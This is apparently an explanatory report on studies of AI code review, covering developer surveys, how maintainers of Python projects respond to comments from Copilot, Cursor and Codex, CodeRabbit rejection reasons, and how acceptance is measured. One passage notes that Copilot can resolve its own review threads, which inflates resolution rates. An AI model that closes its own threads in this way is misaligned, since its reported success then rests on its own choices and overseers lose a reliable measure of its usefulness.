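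Developers kept questions of design and purpose for themselves. Most (71%) said their own reviews had shifted towards such questions since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem. One interviewee was reluctant to let an agent take over reviewing because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

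This division of labour works only if the AI reliably catches the smaller faults, but 54% of developers said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. If reviewers concentrate on design and the AI overlooks a wrong condition, nobody may notice it. Different people answered these two questions, so the survey can't show how many reviewers have stopped checking details despite not trusting the AI to check them.

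Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI had cleared away routine comments, but others made it because they had too many pull requests to read every line. One had lost the patience to "sit and read line by line".

### Faster reviews and a longer queue

Among the developers, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Newman and colleagues found no sign, however, that the people who used AI had less trouble keeping up with their pull requests.

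People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. People who had seen AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing did not report less difficulty than those who hadn't. Using AI for review or seeing its comments more often wasn't linked to less difficulty either.

The researchers think it more likely that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help than that AI made the problem worse. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that he could spend "8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews".

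The review load has also grown. Since the arrival of AI-written code, 60% of developers have received overly large pull requests more often, and 13% less often. Keeping up has become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. A reviewer who handles each change faster can still fall behind if the changes get bigger and arrive more often.

Checking the AI's comments also takes time. Twenty-eight percent of developers found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. One interviewee avoided running AI reviews on other people's pull requests because it would have meant "taking on the responsibility of verifying all of the things" the AI wrote.

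The survey can't show how these developers would have coped without AI. Only 18% of respondents had never used it for review, and they may have had fewer or simpler pull requests to begin with. Still, the results undermine the idea that giving reviewers an AI tool is enough to clear a backlog. The developers' preferred remedy was for authors to check their own code, by hand or with AI, before requesting review.

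### Complaints that a better prompt did not settle

Two years after Alami's first interviews, developers were still complaining about length. In the 2026 survey, 53% of respondents said AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, 42% said they were nitpicky that often, and 35% said they were inaccurate that often. The complaint about length therefore isn't limited to GPT-4o.

Twenty-six percent of developers had told the AI to change the length, tone or format of its comments, much as Alami and colleagues did with their second prompt, but few of them counted this among the most helpful things they had tried. Developers rated it far below running several passes or having more than one agent review the same change, which 55% had done.

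This is consistent with the enthusiasm for the second prompt, because Alami and colleagues never asked the engineers to choose between a clearer review and a more complete one. The company's developers had tried both kinds of improvement, and seem to have cared more about what the AI found than how it worded its findings.

In the survey, 31% of developers who had worked before AI-written code said that authors now took their review comments less personally, and 12% disagreed. Authors may feel less attached to code that an agent wrote, and a reviewer can also blame the AI for criticism. One interviewee imagined telling an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code", and the author replying that they didn't know why the AI had written it that way. BeeWare's policy doesn't allow reviewers to blame the AI for their comments.

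AI comments can embarrass the person who sends them, too. An interviewee described an agent that "went rogue" and covered someone's pull request with comments of doubtful value. He was ashamed when this happened in his name, and tended to take it personally when it happened to him. Another interviewee stopped his agent from posting by itself after colleagues complained that it was too verbose, and now sifts through its comments first. (Developers are not always polite in return, to judge by the title of *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how they respond to comments from review agents.)

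Only 19% of developers said that code authors expressed frustration with AI comments at least half the time, while 45% said that authors failed to engage with the comments at least that often. One interviewee thought that some authors saw an AI review and concluded that no human had looked at their code.

Developers worried about losing the chance to teach. Sixty-two percent said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Half also found code review less valuable for learning new ways to program. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs" because authors handed review comments straight to the agents that had written the code.

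Much of this loss may therefore come from using AI to write code rather than to review it. The results were also less clear on whether people still learn the code base by reviewing it. While 43% said code review had become less valuable for this, 38% disagreed, and the difference could be due to chance.

### The argument outside one company

Developers also argue about AI reviews in public, where opinions are more sharply divided. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the claims and attach a quotation to each label. They then worked out by hand how the claims were related and drew a diagram of 67 causes and effects that practitioners describe.

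The researchers settled on a single direction for 64 of these, concluding from the texts, for example, that a heavier load makes reviews shallower. They marked the other three as contested, and two of those concern whether automated review improves the quality and security of code. Supporters pointed to tools that catch real defects, and one source reported that a commercial tool caught about 82% of planted bugs. Critics replied that such tools flag style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load, or give confident security warnings about safe code. Both sides could be right, since models often do much better on planted bugs than on real ones.

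Writers also disagreed about leaving the details to AI. Some thought it freed reviewers to think about architecture, which many developers in Newman and colleagues' survey described as their work. Others feared that people would approve results without understanding how the code produced them. "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish," one wrote. Agarwal and colleagues call the result comprehension debt, meaning that the code works today but nobody understands it well enough to fix or extend it later.

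Public discussion of accountability largely matches the interviews. One writer argued that reviews improve if a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors then know they are responsible for the output. Another complained that AI reviewers rarely pass on knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that automated review weakens shared ownership of the code, partly because people read the code less closely.

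The study shows the range of opinions but not how common each one is. The researchers searched for opposing views and had the model read each text twice, once for the harms of AI and once for its benefits. People with strong opinions also post more, and some of the articles came from companies that sell review tools. Others may have been written partly by AI. Agarwal and colleagues present their diagram as claims for other researchers to test.

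### What the engineers knew when they answered

The 20 engineers knew which review came from ChatGPT, so their reactions could reflect their existing views of AI as well as the text itself. The tech lead might have found the same neutral wording cold if he had believed a colleague wrote it, and the senior developer might have felt warmer towards ChatGPT's review if she had thought someone had spent an hour on it.

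Researchers would have to show people the same review under different names to separate the two. The nearest evidence is the experiment on proposed code revisions described earlier, in which an AI label had no clear effect on whether people accepted them. But accepting a revision is different from taking criticism of one's own code.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. The engineers always discussed the human reviews first, so they judged ChatGPT's with those fresh in mind. Their peers were also anonymous strangers. Colleagues who have to keep working together might write more gently, and an author who knows a blunt colleague well might not mind the bluntness. Most of the engineers said anonymity made no difference to how they reviewed, but they may not have been able to tell.

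Interviews are a good way to learn what people find tiring or hurtful, and why they ignore a comment or avoid a reviewer. When Alami and colleagues sent the engineers a summary of their findings, nearly all of the 16 who replied agreed with each part of it. This suggests the researchers had understood the engineers correctly, but it isn't evidence that the engineers had judged the reviews correctly.

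People are less reliable judges of whether a review is any good. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers' confidence had little relation to how much they had missed. The 78% who told Newman and colleagues that AI had improved their reviews may be right, but the survey did not count defects, so this can't be checked. Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, detailed explanations raised people's trust in GPT-4o but not their agreement with it.

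The findings also depend on who was asked. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that authors now ignored more comments, repeated more mistakes and showed less respect for reviewers' time. The survey respondents reported the opposite on all three. The researchers had picked most of the interviewees for their heavy review load, and some worked on old code that AI tools handle badly, so their experience may have been worse than most developers'. The survey is limited too, because only 9% of the people invited took part, and many of its questions relied on respondents' memory of how reviews used to be.

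Developers don't always do what they say they would. Alami and colleagues inferred from the interviews how quickly and fully each engineer would act on a review, but did not track what the engineers later changed in their code.

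## How maintainers of Python projects answer review comments from AI agents

Public GitHub projects preserve review comments and replies, so researchers can study how developers respond without relying on anyone's memory. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (July 2026), Cynthia and colleagues studied 54,713 comments that three code review agents (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) posted in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 71% of the comments as resolved. They rarely replied to the others, but when they explained a rejection, the most common reason was that the code was meant to work that way.

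The researchers chose active projects by requiring minimum numbers of stars, pull requests and contributors. Projects written mainly in Python also contain other kinds of files, so some comments had little to do with Python. One exchange in Ray, for example, was about a Dockerfile, which describes the environment a program runs in.

### Products built on general models

Maintainers' responses to agents are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a chat model's review. A developer who pastes code into ChatGPT picks the model, writes the prompt and reads the answer in private. With an agent, the vendor makes most of the choices, and the comments appear on the pull request, where the whole project can see them.

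*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 specifically to review code for Codex. In OpenAI's own evaluation, people judged reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 with a default prompt and only the diff found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The specially trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

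The agents have also changed since the study. The paper's cut-off date of December 2023 must be a mistake, because GitHub didn't open Copilot code review to all subscribers until February 2025 (GitHub, 2025), and Cursor's review agent, Bugbot, left beta that July (Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*). Nearly all the comments must therefore date from 2025 or the first half of 2026. Some probably predate March 2026, when GitHub rebuilt Copilot's reviewer, partly to reduce unhelpful comments. Bugbot now runs on Composer 2.5, a model Cursor trained.

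Cynthia and colleagues also found comments by the agents Claude and Devin, but only 78 in total, so they left both out of the main analysis.

### How many comments developers resolved

| Agent | Comments | Resolved | Resolution rate | Functional defects, as a share of resolved comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 33,265 | 73% | 18% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 4,554 | 67% | 88% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 1,242 | 55% | 89% |

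The paper's abstract mislabels Copilot's resolution rate as its share of all resolved comments. The actual share was 85%, mostly because Copilot posted 83% of the comments. Any overall figure from the study therefore largely reflects Copilot's results.

A resolved comment was not necessarily useful, since developers can resolve a thread to dismiss it, and some projects require them to resolve every thread before a merge. The ranking of the agents also depends on the measure. Zhao, writing for Cursor, had a language model judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time of the merge, and reported rates of 78% for Bugbot, 47% for Copilot and 45% for Codex.

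### What the agents comment on

Copilot comments on a wide range of issues. Of its resolved comments, 22% suggested a different way to write the code, 20% concerned documentation and 18% reported functional defects. Nearly nine in ten of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex reported functional defects. Copilot's mix is closer to that of human review, where about three quarters of the issues are evolvability issues, which make code harder to understand or change.

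The vendors designed the agents mainly to report bugs and other high-priority issues. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only issues in its two highest priority classes on GitHub. A team that wants it to flag typos in documentation has to request this in its AGENTS.md file. Cursor's *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install* introduced Bugbot as a tool for catching potential bugs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a comment is worth posting only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the harm a false alarm would do. By that standard, even a correct comment about style can do more harm than good.

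Cynthia and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, to sort the comments by type. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels (0.74 out of 1).

By the paper's counts, developers accepted 67% of the functional comments and 74% of the evolvability comments. For this comparison, a comment counted as accepted if someone had resolved it or said they had applied it. The paper's text describes functional defects as having the highest resolution rates, but the percentages it cites are the shares in the last column of the table above.

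One likely reason for the gap is that a developer can judge a proposed variable name at a glance but may have to trace the code to check whether a reported bug is real. The gap could also come from differences between the agents, since Cursor and Codex report mostly functional defects and have lower resolution rates than Copilot.

The type of comment may explain why Cursor's rate was lower than Copilot's, because 67% is about average for functional comments. It doesn't explain Codex's 55%. Cynthia and colleagues suggest that how familiar developers are with each agent and how it fits into a project's workflow may also matter.

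### Core developers and everyone else

The researchers measured experience by counting the pull requests each developer had written or reviewed in a project. They classed the top 20% as core developers and the rest as peripheral. This measures involvement in one project rather than skill or years of programming, so someone with 20 years of Python experience who sends a first fix to Django counts as a peripheral developer there.

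Core developers accounted for 78% of the resolved Copilot comments, 55% of Cursor's and 58% of Codex's, and about 76% overall. Cynthia and colleagues conclude that experienced developers are mainly responsible for implementing the agents' suggestions.

Core developers account for 76% of the resolved comments in the study, but that doesn't mean they accept comments more readily than other developers. They open more pull requests, so they probably receive more comments. Suppose the agents post 800 comments on core developers' pull requests and 200 on everyone else's. If core developers resolve 65% of theirs and the others resolve 80%, core developers still account for 76% of the resolved comments. Readers can't compare the two groups' resolution rates because the paper doesn't report how many comments each group received.

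According to the paper, the two groups were similar in size, but one could still have received far more comments than the other.

These figures have two other problems. The researchers sorted the resolved comments by who opened the pull request, not by who closed the thread. GitHub also lets anyone with write access to the project close threads (*Update conversation resolution permissions*, 2018), so a maintainer may have closed some of those on a newcomer's pull request. The breakdown also leaves out about 6,400 of the resolved comments, including 40% of Cursor's.

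Peripheral developers accounted for a larger share of the resolved comments on functional defects than of those on design, naming or documentation. Cynthia and colleagues suggest the reason is that design comments require more knowledge of the project. But the pattern could also result from which agent a project uses. Cursor and Codex comment mainly on functional defects, and peripheral developers accounted for 45% of Cursor's resolved comments and 42% of Codex's, compared with 22% of Copilot's. The type of comment may not matter if projects that use Cursor or Codex have more peripheral developers.

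The researchers recommend that agents give peripheral developers concrete fixes and core developers higher-level advice. This might work, but the study didn't test which kind of advice each group accepts more often.

### What developers wrote under unresolved comments

Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of those (7%) got a reply. One possible reason is that, according to GitHub, Copilot can't see replies to its comments and won't answer them, although other people on the project can read them.

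The researchers read 470 of these discussions and grouped them by the developer's response. The percentages in the table below are shares of each group's replies.

| Developer's response | All | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 114 | 54 (19%) | 60 (32%) |
| The design is intentional | 112 | 81 (29%) | 31 (17%) |
| The suggestion is wrong | 67 | 32 (11%) | 35 (19%) |
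| Disagreed with or questioned the comment | 39 | 25 (9%) | 14 (8%) |
| Needs more discussion | 36 | 20 (7%) | 16 (9%) |
| Passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 | 24 (8%) | 7 (4%) |
| Put it off until later | 25 | 16 (6%) | 9 (5%) |
| The drawback is acceptable | 19 | 13 (5%) | 6 (3%) |
| The code already handles it | 12 | 9 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| The comment has little value | 11 | 8 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
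| Unclassified | 4 | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 470 | 284 | 186 |

Developers rejected or disputed the comment in 260 of the 470 unresolved discussions (55%). In almost a quarter, they had accepted the comment, often with a reply as short as "Fixed" or "Done", but nobody had closed the thread. In others, they agreed that there was a problem but put off fixing it, handed it to someone else or asked for ideas.

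#### Intentional design

In Opik, a tool for testing and monitoring applications built on language models, an agent suggested a different way of logging. The developer replied, "No, the idea is to use add logs to the docker stream." In Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, an agent pointed out that an alert was slow to disappear. The developer replied that this was "Desired behaviour" and that the alert only had to be gone the next time the page loaded.

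The agent in the Sentry case had described the program's behaviour correctly but lacked information about what the team wanted. As with the sale goods in `order_total`, better reasoning about the code wouldn't have supplied that information.

The researchers also put team preferences in this category. In a Microsoft sample project, an agent suggested that the code handle a missing value. The team had discussed this and preferred to let the program fail with an error. This choice can be sensible because an error is easier to notice than a wrong result, but it looks like an oversight to an outsider.

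An agent may raise a point again even after a maintainer has explained the decision in a reply. GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat a dismissed comment when it reviews a pull request again. The project's AGENTS.md file is a better place for the explanation. According to Zhao, Bugbot can now turn developers' replies into rules for later reviews if the project has switched this feature on.

#### Wrong suggestions and fixes already in place

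Most of the wrong suggestions were false positives or misunderstandings of the code. In PostHog, an agent objected to the grammar of a message, and the developer replied that it already used the singular correctly. The researchers classed only four of the 67 cases as hallucinations, in which the agent had made something up. In one, an agent warned that a change to Ray had removed steps for setting up Java and would break the build. The developer answered that those steps had never existed.

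Agents also warned about problems that the code already handled. In MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, an agent warned about a possible problem with an input. The developer replied, "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." The agent could have avoided this mistake without any knowledge of the project. GPT-4 Turbo made a similar mistake in Ray when it misread two nearby branches.

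Wrong suggestions or existing fixes came up in 79 discussions (17%). This share doesn't measure the agents' false-positive rate, because developers may have ignored most wrong comments or closed them without replying.

#### Disagreement, delay and dismissal

Some developers disagreed with a comment without showing that it was wrong. When an agent flagged a timing issue in Ray, the developer answered, "I don't think there's a bug here". The researchers did not check who was right, so some rejected comments may have pointed to real defects.

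Other developers put the work off. An agent flagged some buttons in Sentry that did nothing yet, and the developer promised to return to them after learning more about the part of the system the buttons would use. In Onyx, another Python project, a developer said a later pull request would fix the issue. Nobody checked whether the developers kept these promises.

Developers sometimes accepted a drawback temporarily. One Sentry developer left a display problem alone because the team hadn't decided what the page would look like. An agent that comments on unfinished work will often raise points that are correct but too early to be useful.

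The researchers found only 11 replies that dismissed a comment as having little value. The paper takes its title from a reply in smolagents, a Python library for building AI agents, where a developer told Copilot, "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". The count may understate how often developers felt that way, because people who think a comment is worthless probably don't bother to answer it.

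#### Different answers from core and peripheral developers

Core developers said the design was intentional in 29% of their replies, compared with 17% for peripheral developers. Peripheral developers more often called a suggestion wrong (19% compared with 11%) or accepted it (32% compared with 19%).

Core developers wrote 81 of the 112 replies (72%) that rejected a comment because the design was intentional. A summary in the paper incorrectly states that core developers rejected over 72% of comments for this reason.

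Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the replies were independent, but several may come from the same person or project. A plausible explanation from Cynthia and colleagues is that people who know a project well can recognise a deliberate choice, while a contributor may need no special knowledge to see that a suggestion is factually wrong.

If so, peripheral developers may sometimes accept a suggestion that undoes a deliberate choice because they don't know it was deliberate. The higher share of acceptances in their replies fits this idea, but they may also have received better suggestions or felt less free to refuse. The study didn't examine whether the accepted suggestions were good.

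The reasons also varied by agent. Developers called the design intentional in 32% of the discussions about Cursor's comments, 21% of those about Copilot's and 16% of those about Codex's. They called 21% of Codex's suggestions wrong, compared with 14% of Copilot's and 13% of Cursor's, but the figure for Codex comes from just 12 replies.

### Comments with a ready-made fix

GitHub lets a reviewer attach replacement code to a comment, which the pull request's author can apply with a couple of clicks. Developers accepted 75.5% of the agents' comments that included such a suggestion and 64.6% of those that didn't. The suggestion seemed to matter more for functional comments (74% accepted with one, 61% without) than for evolvability comments (76% and 69%).

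Developers accepted about 1.8 comments without a suggestion for each one they didn't accept. For comments with a suggestion, they accepted about 3.1 for each one they didn't, which gives an odds ratio of 1.69. The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a comment relates to its odds of acceptance when the other measured features stay the same. After adjustment for other features, such as length and clarity, the odds ratio was 1.62. For a comment with a 65% chance of acceptance, that would mean an increase to about 75%.

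The suggestion may not account for all of this increase. Agents can most easily supply replacement code when the fix is small and obvious, and developers might have accepted those comments even without the code. In `order_total`, an agent could offer to replace `total > 100` with `total >= 100`, and the author could apply the change in seconds. A fix for the delivery fee would be harder to supply, because somebody first has to decide whether `shipping.py` should return euros or `pricing.py` should convert the cents. An experiment that randomly removed the replacement code from some comments would show how much difference it makes.

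Developers accepted 84% of the comments that gave no explanation, a higher rate than for comments that gave one. But only about 1% of the comments lacked an explanation, and most of the unexplained comments they accepted dealt with documentation, layout or names. Simple fixes such as typos need no explanation, so the high rate doesn't mean that agents should stop giving reasons. Comments that cited a rule had slightly better odds of acceptance (an odds ratio of 1.14), as did those that named a benefit (1.09) or gave an example (1.08).

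### Length and wording

The length of a comment made little difference to whether it was accepted. Accepted comments had a median length of 356 characters, compared with 405 for the others. The gap was wider for functional comments, at 480 and 634 characters, and there was no significant difference for evolvability comments.

More than half of the respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey said that AI comments were too wordy at least half the time. A developer can resent a long comment and still fix the bug it describes, so the fact that a comment was resolved doesn't show how long anyone spent reading it.

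The language model Llama 3.1 70B also rated each comment's relevance, clarity and conciseness from 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 2% to 6% higher odds of acceptance. Maintainers who know the project might have judged relevance quite differently from the model.

All the features together predicted acceptance poorly. Cynthia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.58 for their statistical model, which means it would score a randomly chosen accepted comment above a randomly chosen unaccepted one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results mainly describe Copilot. When the researchers analysed Cursor and Codex separately, the features predicted little, and there was too little data for reliable estimates.

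Factors the study did not measure therefore account for most of how maintainers respond to a comment. These probably include whether the comment is correct and how important the problem is. The researchers themselves mention the reviewer's authority and the project's circumstances.

An earlier study by Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, also found that comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes, and it found the same for concise comments. It covered 16 older review tools, most of which used OpenAI's models, in projects that weren't limited to Python. The researchers used language models to compare each comment with later changes to the file and judge whether the developer had made the requested change, rather than counting resolved threads.

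Developers also acted more often on comments about a particular block of changed lines than on comments about a whole file. With a file-level comment, the developer first has to work out which lines it refers to. Sun and colleagues found that developers were more likely to act on reviews they had triggered by hand than on automatic ones. Someone who asks for a review may be more willing to make changes, or may ask when changes are still easy. Cynthia and colleagues did not analyze how reviews were triggered, although Copilot reviews can be started by hand or automatically.

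## Why acceptance rates differ between projects, tools and companies

In the Python projects covered by *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, developers marked 71% of the agents' comments as resolved. In a study of another agent, CodeRabbit, developers answered about one in eleven comments, accepting 36.4% of those and rejecting 56.3%. The 71% covers every comment the agents posted, answered or not, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily make CodeRabbit the worse reviewer.

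### Counting only the comments with a reply

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 239 GitHub projects in ten programming languages, including Python. CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments on lines of code in these projects. The researchers kept the 31,073 that a developer had replied to.

The researchers read 297 of these exchanges and classified the replies. They counted a reply as an acceptance if the developer changed the code or promised to, for example by opening an issue, and as a discussion if the developer brought in a colleague by name. They counted any other reply as a rejection. GPT-5.1 then labelled the remaining exchanges, and its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (0.74 out of 1). Replies that only asked CodeRabbit a question counted as rejections, so the 56.3% rejection rate may be somewhat too high.

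A project's acceptance rate can depend heavily on which comments a study counts. In an invented example, an agent posts 1,000 comments in each of two projects. Developers reply to 100 comments in each, accepting 36, rejecting 57 and referring 7 to a colleague. Without replying, they also fix 650 of the problems raised in the other comments in the first project, but only 100 in the second.

| | First project | Second project |
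|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of comments with a reply | 36 of 100 (36%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| Accepted, out of all comments | 686 of 1,000 (69%) | 136 of 1,000 (14%) |

These projects would look the same in a study of replies. In the real data, developers wrote replies accepting 3.4% of all CodeRabbit's comments and rejecting 5.3%. The study doesn't show what they did about the 91% they never answered.

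Developers who don't reply to an AI comment may agree with it and simply change the code. Those who disagree have more reason to reply, especially since CodeRabbit can learn from their feedback. But some developers may not reply because they don't care about the comment, and many developers in Newman and colleagues' company survey said that code authors often failed to engage with AI comments.

Replies in the Python projects were not much more favorable than replies to CodeRabbit. Developers rejected or disputed 55% of the comments in the unresolved discussions, so Copilot, Cursor and Codex would also have looked unpopular in a study limited to those discussions.

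The choice of projects may also have affected the CodeRabbit figures. Lin and colleagues kept only projects with more than 20 pull requests in which someone had addressed CodeRabbit by name, so these developers probably talked to the tool more than most.

The 36.4% is also an average from September 2023 to September 2025. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month, so the latest version in the study probably did better than the average.

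### Why developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments

Lin and colleagues sorted the 17,500 rejections by reason:

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 24% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18% |
| The comment went beyond the purpose of the pull request | 10% |
| Someone had already made or planned the change | 5% |

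In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a helper function used two names without importing them, but the developer had removed the function. The researchers attributed 43% of the false positives to mistakes like this, in which the agent misread the code directly under review. They attributed another 43% to a poor understanding of how the whole system was meant to work, and only 10% to the agent not having seen code in other files.

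Other comments were correct but unwelcome. In a Python test of public holidays in Portugal, CodeRabbit suggested replacing a series of similar checks with a loop. The developer answered that the existing code was "still human-readable". In another project, the developer of a prototype didn't want error handling yet.

The type of comment made almost no difference to the overall rate. Developers rejected 56.2% of the comments on functional problems and 56.7% of those on evolvability. The reasons did differ, however. Developers rejected 35% of the functional comments as invalid, compared with 25% of the evolvability comments. They rejected 32% of the evolvability comments because they preferred the code as it was, compared with 21% of the functional ones. (The paper also reports high acceptance for comments on naming, layout and testing, but it has only five to eight examples of each.)

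Lin and colleagues suggest using a small language model to remove comments that developers would probably reject. In a test, their best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged.

If it did equally well on 1,000 comments with the study's overall mix of replies, it would remove about 490 of the 563 rejected comments, but also about 230 of the 437 that developers had accepted or discussed. Accepted or discussed comments would rise from 44% to 74% of those remaining. A tool can therefore have a high acceptance rate because it withholds many comments, including more than half of the useful ones in this example.

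### One comment, five verdicts

Studies also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose an agent reviewing `pricing.py` suggests replacing `total > 100` with `total >= 100`. The author asks the shop and learns that the discount should apply only above 100 euros, so the code is right and the description is wrong. The author corrects it, replies "Good catch, fixed" and resolves the thread. A week later, the shop cancels the discount and the team abandons the pull request.

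| Measure | Verdict on the comment |
|---|---|
| Someone resolved the thread | Success |
| The developer's reply agrees | Success |
| A later change deals with the problem | Success |
| The developer adopted the suggested code | Failure |
| The project merged the pull request | Failure |

The comment was useful because it exposed a real contradiction between the code and its description. The last two measures don't count it as useful, but the first three can count comments that aren't useful.

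Resolved threads are the easiest to count, but people can resolve a thread to dismiss a comment, and even a sincere attempt at a fix may fail. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a Python function that reads a quantity from text. It should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer notices that it accepts "-3". The author's fix might look like this:

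```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    quantity = int(text)
    if quantity < 0:
        raise ValueError("Quantity must be positive")
    return quantity
```

The reviewer's example now causes an error, as it should, but the function still accepts zero. The author might fix that too by moving the check to another function, but a later change to that function could bring the fault back, and the thread would stay marked as resolved throughout.

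Alenezi simulated such histories with small Python programs. When a problem remained, a rule that counted it as solved once the line with the review comment had changed was wrong 73% of the time. Alenezi wrote the faulty fixes and decided how often they occurred, so this figure isn't an estimate for real projects.

The person who raised or received a comment may not be the one who resolves it. In the Python projects, agents alone resolved about 1,600 of the comments. Alenezi points out that Copilot can now resolve comments automatically and that GitHub hasn't published how Copilot decides which ones to resolve. If a tool closes its own threads, a high resolution rate partly reflects the tool's decisions about which threads to close.

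### Whether the suggested code was merged

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 comment threads from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025, and checked what happened to the replacement code suggested in them. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and that change remained in the merged version.

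Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' 88,011 suggestions and 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people. In the Python projects, developers accepted 75.5% of the agents' comments that included replacement code. The projects and the mix of agents differed, but the way acceptance was measured probably explains much of the gap between the agents' two rates. In the Python study, a comment counted as accepted if a person had resolved the thread, whatever happened to the code.

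Zhong and colleagues' rule leaves out some useful comments. They examined 383 agent suggestions that developers had not adopted, all from threads in which someone had responded. The most common reason was that the suggested code was incorrect (29%), but in 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem another way.

In another 11%, a developer claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no corresponding commit. Measures based on replies can't detect this discrepancy. Lin and colleagues, for example, counted a reply like "fixed in new commit" as an acceptance without checking the code.

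#### How agents' comments differed from people's

More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code sought to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something. They also shared knowledge about the project in 4% to 6% of their comments. A question can be useful even if the code stays the same, so a measure based on code changes undervalues this part of human review.

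The subject of a suggestion doesn't explain why developers adopted the agents' suggestions less often than people's. They adopted 17% of the agents' suggested improvements and 59% of people's. For defects, the figures were 17% and 54%.

Human reviewers may have been more selective about suggesting code. They included replacement code in 21% of their threads, compared with 57% for agents, perhaps mainly when the fix was simple and certain. They can also insist on a change or refuse to approve the pull request, while its author can usually ignore an agent without consequences.

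Human comments were easier to read, scoring 67 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 43 to 44 for agents. The study also compared the length of the exchanges, though not the number of words. At least 85% of the threads that agents started ended after the first comment, compared with just over half of those in which people reviewed human-written code. Studies of replies therefore leave out most of what agents post, which is another reason to be careful with them.

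The researchers identified agents by their account names, so they counted a ChatGPT comment as human if a developer posted it under their own name. The 56.5% may therefore include some suggestions from chat models.

Adopted suggestions don't necessarily improve the code. Those from agents added 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for those from people. The agents' suggestions also made the code slightly more complex, while people's made it slightly simpler. These differences are small, and fixing a missing check usually requires adding code.

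#### Older tools in the same projects as people

Sun and colleagues also looked for code changes, and compared four of the older review tools with human reviewers in the same projects, some of which contained Python. Developers addressed 60% of the human comments, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the tools' comments, depending on the tool.

The human figure is close to the 56.5% in Zhong and colleagues' study. Both are based on code changes, whereas the 71% from the Python projects is the share of comments resolved, so the higher number doesn't mean that agents outperform people.

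Sun and colleagues looked only at later changes to the file under review. Suppose an agent comments on the delivery fee in `pricing.py`, and the author fixes the problem by making `shipping.py` return euros. The comment would count as unaddressed because `pricing.py` didn't change. About 65% of the comments in the study were on files that didn't change again before the merge.

The tools' rates also include comments that nobody could act on. Developers addressed 4.2% of the comments from ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used of the four, but 40% of all its comments contained no specific suggestion. Some only summarised the code.

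### Merge rates and noise

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure: whether the project merged the pull request. Their data came from repositories with AI-generated code, and they give no separate results for Python. They compared 2,456 pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. The last row combines three of their groups.

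| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without a merge | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Both | 999 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that agents can't effectively replace human reviewers. That may be true, but merge rates are weak evidence for it. If no person commented on a pull request, perhaps nobody on the project wanted the change or even noticed it, which would make it less likely to be merged whatever the agent wrote. A good review can also lower the merge rate by leading a project to reject a bad change.

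The paper contrasts these results with a report by Qodo, a company that sells a review tool. According to Qodo, 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is switched on. The two findings don't conflict, because Qodo's figure measures how often people comment, not what happens to the pull request afterwards.

To measure noise, the researchers took the 98 pull requests that only agents had reviewed and that the project had closed without merging. They counted comments as signal if they contained keywords related to serious problems, such as crashes, security and poor performance, and counted all other comments as noise. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal.

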